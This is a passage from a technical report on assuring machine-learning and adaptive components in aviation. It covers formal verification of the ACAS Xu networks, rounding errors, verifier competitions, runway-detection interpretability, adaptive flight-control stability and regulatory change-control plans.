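Suppose y must never exceed 2 when x lies between −1 and 2. Each unit either passes its total through (on) or outputs zero (off), which gives four cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible values of x | y | Can y exceed 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 2 | x | No, because x is at most 2 |
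| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | No, because −x is at most 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | No |

No case allows a violation, so the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 2, the first case would give a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

This small network is the running example in a paper that made such proofs practical for larger networks, by Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. (They describe its output as always equal to its input, but that is true only when x is zero or more.)

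A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. To avoid checking every case, verifiers first calculate limits on each unit. In the example, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so y is at most 3. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it ignores that both units can't be large together. Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. Above zero, h₂ is off and y is at most 2, and below zero, h₁ is off and y is at most 1. In a large network, a few well-chosen splits may settle most of the other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled the rest.

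### The collision-avoidance networks

Their main test was an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It issues advice on whether to turn and in which direction. To save memory, researchers replaced its table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

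Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not show how the networks behave between the simulated cases. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties the networks should have and looked for violations.

| Property, in brief | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
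| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 1 each | Both proved |
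| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left turn | 1 | Proved |

The 35 networks that failed the second property were behaving acceptably. They had a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they could give "clear of conflict" the worst score even with the intruder far away. The fault was in the property, which nobody had validated against the intended behaviour. The other counterexample, which the verifier took about 11 hours to find, was a real error in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

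Some of the proved regions are very small. The property about an approaching intruder covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and bearings within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet a second or more. Two aircraft meeting head-on at those speeds cross that range in about 0.15 seconds. Systems in this family update their advice about once a second, so many such encounters would pass through the whole region between two updates.

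### When the computer rounds

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but the aircraft's computer stores only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. A computer that works from left to right in double precision, a common number format, and rounds down gets 0 because it can't store 2⁵³ + 1. If it did the subtraction first, it would get 1. A ReLU applied to this sum, computed from left to right, would therefore output 1 in the proof but 0 in the aircraft.

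The verifier may also use rounded arithmetic. Katz and colleagues did so because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations from the originals if it exceeded one millionth. This made wrong answers less likely, but they acknowledged that it did not rule them out.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that broke properties a verifier had declared proved for a trained network. They also built networks whose weights caused a second verifier to return wrong results. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof by accident.

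One remedy is to prove a stricter property than necessary. If the output must stay below 2, the verifier proves that it stays below 1.99, and engineers show separately that rounding can't change it by more than 0.01. Another is to include the rounding in the proof. Showing that two computers agree to the last bit, as Airbus Helicopters did for its weight estimator, doesn't show that a proof about exact arithmetic applies to either computer, because both may differ from exact arithmetic in the same way.

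### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. The 2026 competition included 3,618 problems on 553 networks, divided into 30 groups.

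| Networks | Adjustable constants in each | Inputs that can vary | What the problems ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties above |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | Whether its output stays close to that of a simpler model |
| Estimators of a component's remaining life, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Whether estimates stay in range, resist small disturbances, and move in the expected direction |
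| Classifiers of small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Whether small changes to an image alter the answer |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel value to all of them |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, finished close behind. Verification has become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed an average of almost three hours per network to prove the first ACAS Xu property. The competition now allows about two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem.

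The number of constants is a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse, since the effect of changing one pixel of an image is far easier to analyse than the effect of changing all of them. The competition's image transformers are the same kind of network as the Stanford runway model, but they have only two or three layers and about 70,000 constants, compared with millions in the Stanford model.

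Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy falls as the range of input changes it must withstand grows. One classifier in the competition got 83.5% of its test images right, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% stayed right when every pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels got 57.2% right, with proofs that 35.5% stayed right under those changes.

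Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, and the fourth-placed entry did so 94 times. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes the error, but a false proof is much harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. An applicant for certification would need a similar check or other good evidence that the verifier works.

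### No formula for a runway

For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Engineers choose an image x₀ that the network handles correctly and ask whether the answer stays the same, or nearly so, for every image x that satisfies

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

For the runway camera, they might require each corner to move by less than two pixels when every brightness value changes by up to one level in 255. Proving this would provide useful evidence about sensor noise, one of the disturbances that EASA wants applicants to consider.

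Ordinary differences between photographs are much larger. If the camera moves slightly to one side, some pixels at the runway's edge change from grey tarmac to green grass, a difference of many brightness levels. One group of VNN-COMP problems covers camera movement, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A photograph taken on a later landing approach will almost certainly lie outside the proved region around every stored image.

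Robustness isn't correctness, either. A network that placed the runway in the middle of every picture would be perfectly robust.

The certifier wants to know whether the network puts the corners in the right place for every image of a runway within the operational design domain. Proving this would require defining the set of all such images in terms of pixel values, which nobody knows how to do. The ACAS Xu properties avoid the problem because distance, bearing and speed are already numbers with a plain meaning.

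A second network can supply the missing definition. In the taxiing problems, an image generator produces a picture of the taxiway from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The steering controller processes that picture. A verifier can treat the generator and controller as one network with those four inputs, and so cover a range of positions instead of one photograph at a time.

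This is an advance on proofs about small changes to stored images, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to draw standing water, the proof does not cover wet taxiways, however wide the range of positions. The applicant still has to show that the generator adequately represents what the camera will see, and can use only samples to do so.

### Looking inside the runway network

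If nobody can specify a runway, engineers might at least check that the network looks for sensible things. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. Valentin and colleagues applied it to the lists of numbers that their runway network computes for the patches of an image. They assumed that each list is roughly a sum of a few recurring patterns, or features:

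z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂.

Here z is the list for one patch, each d is a feature, and each x is the amount of that feature present. An algorithm chose the 512 features so that no patch needed more than eight of them. The sums reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the original lists.

They then divided the features into "content", such as runway edges and threshold markings, and "style", such as the colours typical of one simulator. They did this automatically, by calculating how much each feature's frequency varied between their four image sources, relative to its average, and labelling the half that varied least as content. The patches that activated some of these content features most strongly showed recognisable parts of runways.

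Finally, they estimated how heavily the network relies on each feature by multiplying the feature's influence on the final stage by the average amount present. Content features accounted for 82% of the total.

The 82% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. A second network, trained from scratch instead of starting from a general-purpose image model, scored a statistically indistinguishable 80%, even though its median error was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first network. A measure that doesn't distinguish the better network from the worse one is weak evidence that either is good enough. Some of the 82% may also come from the method, because features that are common everywhere tend both to count as content and to score highly. Repeating the calculation with random weights in the final stage would show how much.

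The automatic test could also miss the shortcut that would most worry a certifier. If the network finds a runway partly by a road beside it, all four sources will show the road, and the feature may count as content. Valentin and colleagues recognise the general problem, giving the example of clear skies in every source, and say that certification would need a formal specification of which features should count. A person looking through the patches might still notice the road. Perhaps the method's best use at present is to give reviewers specific suspicions like this to test, for example by removing the road from an image and seeing whether the predicted corners move.

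The same features can help to detect an image with no usable runway. Using 34 of the 512, a simple classifier gave a picture containing a runway a higher score than one without in about 96% of pairs. The pictures without a runway were crops that left out all four corners, which is an easier test than a runway half covered in snow. (Such a check could also run in flight, as a monitor.)

### Safety Nets

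Collision avoidance allows a much stronger guarantee, because a complete table of correct answers exists. Christensen and colleagues pair small networks with a table of corrections, a design they call a Safety Net. By construction, it agrees with the original table at every grid point. A less accurate network makes the correction table longer but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Because the data covered every grid point, Christensen and colleagues could depart from usual machine learning practice by training and testing on the same data and welcoming memorisation. EASA asks for a bound on generalisation, which is difficult to give for most networks but simple here because the error across the grid is zero.

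| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right unaided | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

The extra lookup time matters little, since the system has to produce only about one answer a second. Memory is the bigger concern. In the vertical system, the corrections take up more than 99% of the memory, even though they cover only about 2% of the grid.

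Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 gigabytes or more that a table-based ACAS X would need, but their simplified versions cover far fewer situations. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each of the same grid points. At one byte per point, that list would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Net in both cases. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink their vertical system to about 20 MiB, but storing two advisories per byte would shrink the list to about 17 MiB. The networks therefore save no memory at this scale. They might at full scale, where each part of the horizontal system could have more than a billion grid points, but that depends on how many errors the networks make with a richer table.

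The Safety Net also loses precision between grid points. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, whereas the Safety Net moves each situation to the nearest point and gives the answer stored there. The horizontal grid has 41 bearings over the full circle, an average of 9 degrees apart, so the aircraft may receive advice for a bearing several degrees from the true one. Its advice in flight may therefore still differ from the original system's, even if the two agree exactly at every grid point.

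An earlier design by Damour and colleagues addressed this with formal proof. They divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the correction table. This gives a guarantee for continuous ranges, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

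When two advisories have almost equal scores, rounding may also cause the aircraft's computer to select a different one than the computer that built the correction table did. The table will then have no entry to correct it. An applicant should therefore repeat the full comparison on the aircraft's own hardware. Checking all 36.5 million points of the vertical system would take about half an hour on a desktop computer, so the comparison should be feasible even on a much slower processor.

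### Which claims this evidence supports

Proofs and complete comparisons are strongest as evidence of correctness, meaning that a component does what its written requirements say. For a component with a few meaningful inputs, a proof can support a claim about an entire stated region, which no amount of testing could do. A proof can also help show that the component has no harmful behavior outside its requirements, such as ordering a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Both claims depend on a trustworthy verifier and on arithmetic that matches the aircraft's.

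For the runway camera, the same methods support a claim that the network is stable under small disturbances. Reviewers can also use interpretability to show that they checked for particular shortcuts. Finding one could justify rejecting the network, but the check doesn't measure the camera's error rate, even if it finds no shortcuts.

A proof that a network meets its requirements does not show that the requirements are right. Katz and colleagues left to later work the question of whether following their networks' advice prevents collisions. The answer depends on how both aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how promptly the aircraft responds, and a proof about the network alone covers none of these.

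## Components that keep learning or adapting after approval

Proofs and test results for a neural network apply to one set of weights. If the weights change after approval, someone has to show that the component is still acceptable. How hard this is depends on who makes the change and whether anyone can check it before it affects a flight.

### Frozen, updated and learning components

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The distinction depends on whether the algorithm remains under its designer's direct control. Some engineers call these "offline" and "online" learning, but the FAA avoids those terms because people might think they refer to the internet.

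Learned AI includes components that receive updates, and these need more from a certifier than components that never change.

| Case | What changes after approval | What the authority can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | The exact component that will fly | A runway camera that keeps its original weights |
| Frozen, with periodic updates | The developer replaces one fixed version with another | Each version before its release | The same camera, retrained every few months on newly recorded approaches |
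| Changing in service | The component alters its own parameters | The starting values and the rule that changes them | A flight controller that adjusts itself in the air |

The FAA expects safety assurance for every updated version of a learned component, and accepts that this limits how often developers can issue one. Aircraft may record data for retraining in the meantime. For AI that keeps learning after approval, the agency considers it impossible to qualify each version, so the assurance strategy "will need to address the learning itself". It says such systems may also need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

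The FAA's roadmap gives learning AI a lower priority, and the agency expects it to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) refers readers to the roadmap and adds nothing new on learning systems. EASA does not yet accept learning systems.

A controller can change its parameters in flight without being adaptive. Its main parameters are gains, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by to produce a command. Many aircraft use gain scheduling, in which the computer looks up the gains for the current speed and altitude in a table that engineers filled in beforehand. Rushby notes that there are often as many as 30 sets of gains and that each needs certifying. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study by NASA and Honeywell for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) use "adaptive" only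 for systems that measure their own performance and refine their parameters in response, which can lead to values that no engineer chose.

### Where reinforcement learning belongs

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually produces a learned component, because developers freeze the result before use. It produces a learning component only if the training continues in service. Few operators of passenger aircraft would want that, because learning by trial involves making errors.

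A frozen component of this kind still fits poorly into learning assurance, the scheme that EASA built around labelled data. There are no labels to check, because nobody supplied the right action for each situation. The reward takes their place, and a badly chosen reward can do the same damage as consistently wrong labels. Testing also differs, because a controller's actions determine which situations it meets next. Engineers can test the runway camera on stored images, since its output doesn't alter them, but they need to test a controller in a simulator that responds to its actions, and the results are only as reliable as that simulator.

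The EUROCAE report on what ED-324 would need in order to cover reinforcement learning is still a draft, due on 30 June 2027.

### Whether the approval still applies

The usual objection to components that change in service is short:

1. An approval covers a particular configuration, the one for which the applicant supplied evidence.
2. An adaptive component alters its parameters in service, so it leaves that configuration.
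3. Evidence about one configuration supports claims about another only if someone shows that the differences don't matter.
4. Nobody examines the new configuration before it is in use.
5. So the authority has approved something other than what is flying.

In a fleet of 100 aircraft there may soon be 100 different configurations, none of them the one in the applicant's files.

The second premise is weak because it depends on what counts as the configuration. Ordinary controllers also contain numbers that change in flight. Many keep a running total of past errors, so that a small persistent error eventually produces a correction. No certifier regards the aircraft as modified whenever that total changes, because engineers have analysed the fixed rule that updates it. An adaptive controller's gains could be treated the same way. The applicant would then certify the adaptation rule, which never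 changes.

Rushby objects that the software guidance expects a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, and that an adaptive controller is not one. This seems too strong, because, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, the adaptive controller they studied is deterministic once its starting conditions, including everything it has learned, are fully specified.

Adaptive gains and neural network parameters can change a component's behavior more fundamentally than a running total can. In a simple controller, the total contributes a term to the command, and standard theory covers all its possible values at once. A gain multiplies the measurements, so its value can determine whether the aircraft settles down or oscillates. In a neural network that keeps training, the changing parameters can turn the component into any function the network can represent. Certifying the rule that changes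 these values therefore requires showing that every set of values it can reach is acceptable. For simple controllers, control theory has a proof that appears to show this.

### A stability proof for one variable

Let x be the rate at which an aircraft rolls, u the deflection of its ailerons, and r the roll rate the pilot asks for. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dx/dt = −x + 2u.

The −x is the natural damping of the roll, and the 2 is the effectiveness of the ailerons. The designers know the form of this equation and that the second number is positive, but they know neither number. They do know how they would like the aircraft to respond, and they write this down as a reference model with its own roll rate m:

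dm/dt = −3m + 3r.

The controller sets u = pr − qx, where p and q are adjustable gains. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dx/dt = −(1 + 2q)x + 2pr,

which matches the reference model exactly if q = 1 and p = 1.5. Since the designers can't calculate those values, the controller has to find its own way. It compares the aircraft with the model, calls the difference e = x − m, and changes its gains according to

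dq/dt = γex and dp/dt = −γer,

where γ is the adaptation rate, chosen by the designers. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, q increases, which damps the roll. If the pilot is also asking for a roll to the right, p decreases, which weakens the response to the command. Engineers call this arrangement model-reference adaptive control.

To prove it stable, they look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and never increases, rather like the energy of a pendulum with friction. One that works here is

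V = ½e² + (1/γ)[(q − 1)² + (p − 1.5)²].

It combines the tracking error with the distance of the gains from their ideal values. The error changes according to

de/dt = −3e − 2(q − 1)x + 2(p − 1.5)r.

When V is differentiated, the terms that contain the unknown gain errors cancel, because the update rule was designed to make them cancel. What remains is

dV/dt = −3e².

So V never increases, which means the error and the gains stay bounded. The sum of 3e² over all future time can't exceed the starting value of V. If the pilot's commands are bounded, e can't change infinitely fast, so it can't keep producing brief spikes either and must shrink to zero.

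The update rule doesn't contain the ideal gains, and the same proof works for any amount of damping and any positive aileron effectiveness. The proof therefore covers infinitely many gain settings, which testing could not do. If the equations described a real aircraft completely, the reply to the objection would succeed, at least on stability.

### What the proof leaves open

The error between the aircraft and the model can reach zero while the gains are wrong. In a steady roll, the aircraft matches the model whenever p = q + 0.5, so gains of q = 5 and p = 5.5 do as well as the ideal q = 1 and p = 1.5. Once the error is zero, the controller stops adjusting the gains. But with these wrong gains, the aircraft will respond almost four times as fast as the model when the pilot next moves the stick. Varied commands would drive the gains to their ideal values, but a pilot in a long cruise gives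 few commands. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) states that no formal method exists for verifying that the parameters reach the correct solution within a given time.

**Good transients.** The proof gives no deadline, and allows large errors on the way. If both gains start at zero and the initial error is zero, the fact that V never increases guarantees only that

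|e| ≤ √(6.5/γ).

With γ = 1, the error could be as large as 2.5 when the pilot has asked for a roll rate of 1. Raising γ to 650 lowers that limit to 0.1, but faster adaptation has a drawback that does not appear in these equations.

**Stability margins.** For a conventional controller, engineers calculate how much extra gain or delay the system can tolerate before it starts to oscillate, and certifiers are used to seeing these margins. Lyapunov's method proves that a system is stable but doesn't measure how close it is to instability. Nguyen shows that the tolerable delay shrinks as the adaptation rate rises, and writes that the lack of practical tools for analysing stability is perhaps one of the biggest barriers to adaptive control.

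**Unmodelled dynamics.** Real ailerons lag slightly behind the computer's commands. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) shows how such a detail can affect adaptive control, and it is the source of the numbers in the example. The paper adds a fast response that the designers had ignored, equivalent to a lag of about an eighth of a second. With it, the system is stable only while q stays below about 17. The ideal value is 1, so a controller fixed there would have a very large margin.

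An adaptive controller can use up that margin without anyone giving an unusual command. Suppose the pilot holds the wings level in turbulence. Then r and m are both zero, the error e equals x, and the update rule becomes

dq/dt = γx².

A square is never negative, so gusts can only raise the gain. It rises more and more slowly, but without limit. In the equation without the lag, this is harmless because a higher gain only damps the roll more strongly. With the lag, the aircraft flies normally until q passes 17 and then begins to oscillate. Rohrs and colleagues found this pattern in simulation, where a constant command and a small oscillating disturbance led to slow drift followed by sudden divergence.

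Engineers have since found several ways to limit the drift. They can stop adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise, add a term that pulls the gains back, or confine the gains to a fixed range. Nguyen notes that these changes make the controller follow commands less accurately. Wilkinson and colleagues favour L1 adaptive control, which filters the command so that fast adaptation need not reduce robustness. Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues disputed this in 2014, arguing that the filter makes the guaranteed margins worse than those of ordinary adaptive control and that very fast adaptation causes problems of its own.

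### Assumptions about the aircraft

A better proof could include the lag. Rushby describes an approach that splits the argument into two halves. The first is that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation stays small, and the second is that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. Each half depends on the other, but the argument can be sound if each relies only on the other having held up to that moment. Rushby's colleague Tiwari has used a computer and Lyapunov functions to verify properties of one type of adaptive controller.

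Any such proof still needs assumptions about the aircraft. These are hardest to write for damaged aircraft, the case that best justifies adaptation and the one its supporters often have in mind. Rushby thinks it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, since an aircraft might lose any part of any control surface, and the part might come off cleanly or be left flapping. An applicant could assume an undamaged aircraft instead, but a conventional controller already works for that. Supporters cite the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989 after losing all its hydraulics, but Rushby answers that a better-designed aeroplane would be preferable. He finds adaptation more attractive for reducing the number of gain schedules and for trimming individual aircraft more efficiently.

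### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. The effect of its controls varied enormously between thick and thin air, so one of the three built had an adaptive control system, Honeywell's MH-96. The MH-96 raised its gains until it detected the beginnings of an oscillation, then lowered them a little. That aircraft flew with it more than 60 times.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment interfered with the controls as Michael Adams climbed towards 266,000 feet. The aircraft's nose drifted away from the direction of flight. Adams apparently misread an instrument and steered it further off, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, in a steep dive but with enough height to recover. As the air thickened, the MH-96 should have reduced its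 gain in pitch. Instead, the aircraft began to oscillate violently in pitch, with the tail surfaces moving as fast as they could, and the gain stayed too high. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

The investigators attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The adaptive system failed later, which removed the chance of recovery. Rushby's slides attribute the crash to adaptive control, but that was only part of the cause.

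The accident shows how an adaptation rule can fail outside the conditions its designers had in mind. The MH-96 relied on sensing and correcting an oscillation, and it lost that ability when the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed. The one-variable proof also assumes that the controls can always do what the computer commands. The MH-96 had no stability proof of this kind, so the accident doesn't refute one. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight and found that a modern adaptive controller could have kept the aircraft stable. This is plausible, though they designed that controller knowing what had gone wrong.

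### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tested neural networks that adapted in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft follow a reference model, and the network added corrections to the controller's commands. Pilots could test the network against a simulated failure, in which the computer held one side of the horizontal tail still as if it had jammed.

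*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests with the adaptation on and off. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, which requires small, precise corrections. With the simulated failure, adaptation generally improved the response in pitch. In roll, however, it caused a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's slightly late corrections make each swing worse.

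The Lyapunov proof treats r as an external signal and doesn't model the pilot. In formation flight, the pilot chooses r by watching what the aircraft does, and learns how it behaves while the network is changing that behaviour. The aircraft can follow its reference model well while the pilot and the controller together oscillate. Nguyen concludes that adaptive control can't mature until engineers account for the human in the loop. Certifiers therefore need trials with representative pilots as well as a proof about the controller, and those trials must cover the states the controller may have learned.

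### The software objectives, one by one

Wilkinson and colleagues considered whether each group of objectives in DO-178C, the aviation software guidance, would be harder to satisfy for a learning flight controller than for a conventional one. Their example controller learns continuously but uses the new values only when something triggers it, such as a pilot's command or a detected fault.

| Objectives | Assessment | Main reason |
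|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements and source code | Harder | The stability established for the whole system must survive each step down to the code |
| Check that requirements, design and code comply and are traceable | Harder | Reviewers can't easily tell whether the documents capture behaviour that evolves |
| Check memory and processor use | Harder | The worst case may depend on what the controller has learned |
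| Test the program against its requirements | Harder | Tests can't cover all learned states, and the correct result is hard to predict |
| Measure how much of the code the tests execute | Harder, with no adequate method | Executing every line doesn't show which learned states the tests covered |
| Qualify the software tools | Harder | A tool may have to simulate all the behaviour that could evolve |
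| Produce the executable program and load it | Not harder | |
| Follow coding standards, keep programs separate, explain test discrepancies | Possibly not harder | |
| Check connections between software parts and code added by the compiler | Not assessed | |

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the study's table is incomplete, and they did not declare that any objective had failed. Code coverage comes closest to failing. They suggest using formal proofs to check every path through the program, but say this would still fall short of the coverage rule for Level A. The proofs would also leave the learned states unmeasured.

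The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of gains. If each of the two gains in the one-variable controller could take 2,000 distinguishable values, there would be 4 million combinations, which a computer could work through. A controller with ten such gains would have about 10³³, too many to test. Testers would also have to know the correct output for each combination, and the right response to a gust may depend on everything the controller has learned since take-off.

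Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing can't succeed for these components unless analysis guides it. They want applicants to define safety properties for the whole system. These can require the controller to converge in time, ignore noise, and take over smoothly and only when appropriate. Applicants would then use mathematical models and formal methods to carry these properties down to the software. Wilkinson and colleagues believe the current rules allow this approach.

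That last conclusion is optimistic, because by their own account two necessary techniques did not exist: a way to sort the learned states into a manageable number of groups that behave alike, and a way to measure how many of those states the verification had covered. Two years later, Nguyen reported that nobody had certified adaptive flight-control software for commercial airspace, and listed missing design requirements and the difficulty of proving stability among the reasons. Military users have been less cautious. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Boeing uses adaptive control in a guided bomb, which carries no passengers.

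### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators faced a milder version of the problem. Developers of diagnostic software wanted to retrain it as they collected more scans, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes and how the manufacturer will check them. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

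The manufacturer submits the plan with the application for the device. The plan has three parts, and the right-hand column of this table gives a hypothetical example of each for the runway camera.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes, within the device's intended use | Retrain on new approaches to reduce errors in low sun. Add no new types of runway. |
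| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, evaluate performance and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand | Test on approaches from airports absent from the training data. Reject the update if accuracy falls in any listed condition. |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better results in low sun might come with worse results in haze, so test both. |

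If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make a listed change, carry out the protocol and release the update without a new application. If the update misses a criterion, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the list, such as a new medical use, goes through the normal process. The guidance allows automatic updates and versions that differ from one hospital to another, but the manufacturer has to explain how it will control them.

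A plan of this kind answers the objection about configurations by having the authority approve the criteria that every version must meet, instead of each version. Somebody then applies those criteria before patients are exposed. Patients are therefore protected only as well as the tests in the protocol allow, and repeated updates strain those tests more than a single approval does.

If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the risk may be tolerable once, but a manufacturer that produces 20 unacceptable updates over several years has a 64% chance of releasing at least one. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each unacceptable update's chance of passing would have to be about 0.26%, which takes twice as much testing per update under the failure-free testing rule. The manufacturer also needs fresh test data as updates accumulate.

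### Whether the plans would suit aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators already delegate the approval of some changes. When engineers modify an approved system, they first analyse what the change affects, and the change is then classed as minor or major under the rules. In Europe, a manufacturer with an approved design organisation may approve minor changes itself. A predetermined plan could extend this to retraining by defining which retrained networks count as minor changes. The FAA has not proposed such plans, but in its roadmap it calls for "sufficient and proportional strategies" for assuring a revision.

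The runway camera would be a reasonable candidate if it served only as an extra check in clear weather. Developers could replay thousands of recorded approaches through each new version and compare its output with the aircraft's known position. They could keep the evidence about the program if they stored the model's weights in a separate file, as Airbus Helicopters did for its aircraft weight estimator. They would have to repeat any formal proofs, though a computer can do much of that work.

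Replaying recorded flight data wouldn't work for testing a new version of a flight controller. The new version would have given different commands, so the aircraft would have gone somewhere else and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. Developers would need to test every update in simulation and in flight.

The severity of a possible failure also limits which updates can be approved in advance. A protocol using hundreds or thousands of cases can show that a medical device still detects a stated share of tumours, but no protocol of practical length can show that a retrained network fails less than once in a billion hours. Approving the plan in advance doesn't supply that missing evidence, so a network that EASA wouldn't accept at Level A or B when new would be no more acceptable after an update.

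The plans are also of little use for a controller that adapts in flight, because they depend on a pause between making a change and using it, during which someone runs the tests. The one-variable controller changes its gains continuously, and a pause long enough for testing would defeat its purpose. An applicant could write limits on the gains into a plan, but would still face the original problem of showing that every combination within those limits is safe.

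For cars, the effect of such plans would depend on the country. Under United Nations Regulation 156, which applies in Europe, a carmaker must have an approved system for managing software updates. It must assess whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If so, the authority must extend the approval before the update goes out. A predetermined plan could spare carmakers and authorities some of those extensions. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally don't need federal permission to change the software. The regulator usually steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. A plan approved in advance would be a new obligation there, and carmakers would have little reason to volunteer for it.

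## Why confidence in a system and confidence in its learned parts do not transfer

A test result, proof or update plan usually covers one component, but an authority approves a whole aircraft or car, so someone has to use evidence about the component to judge the system. After a few years of service, people are also tempted to judge the component by the system's record. Both inferences can fail, for different reasons.

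### From a good detector to a safe car

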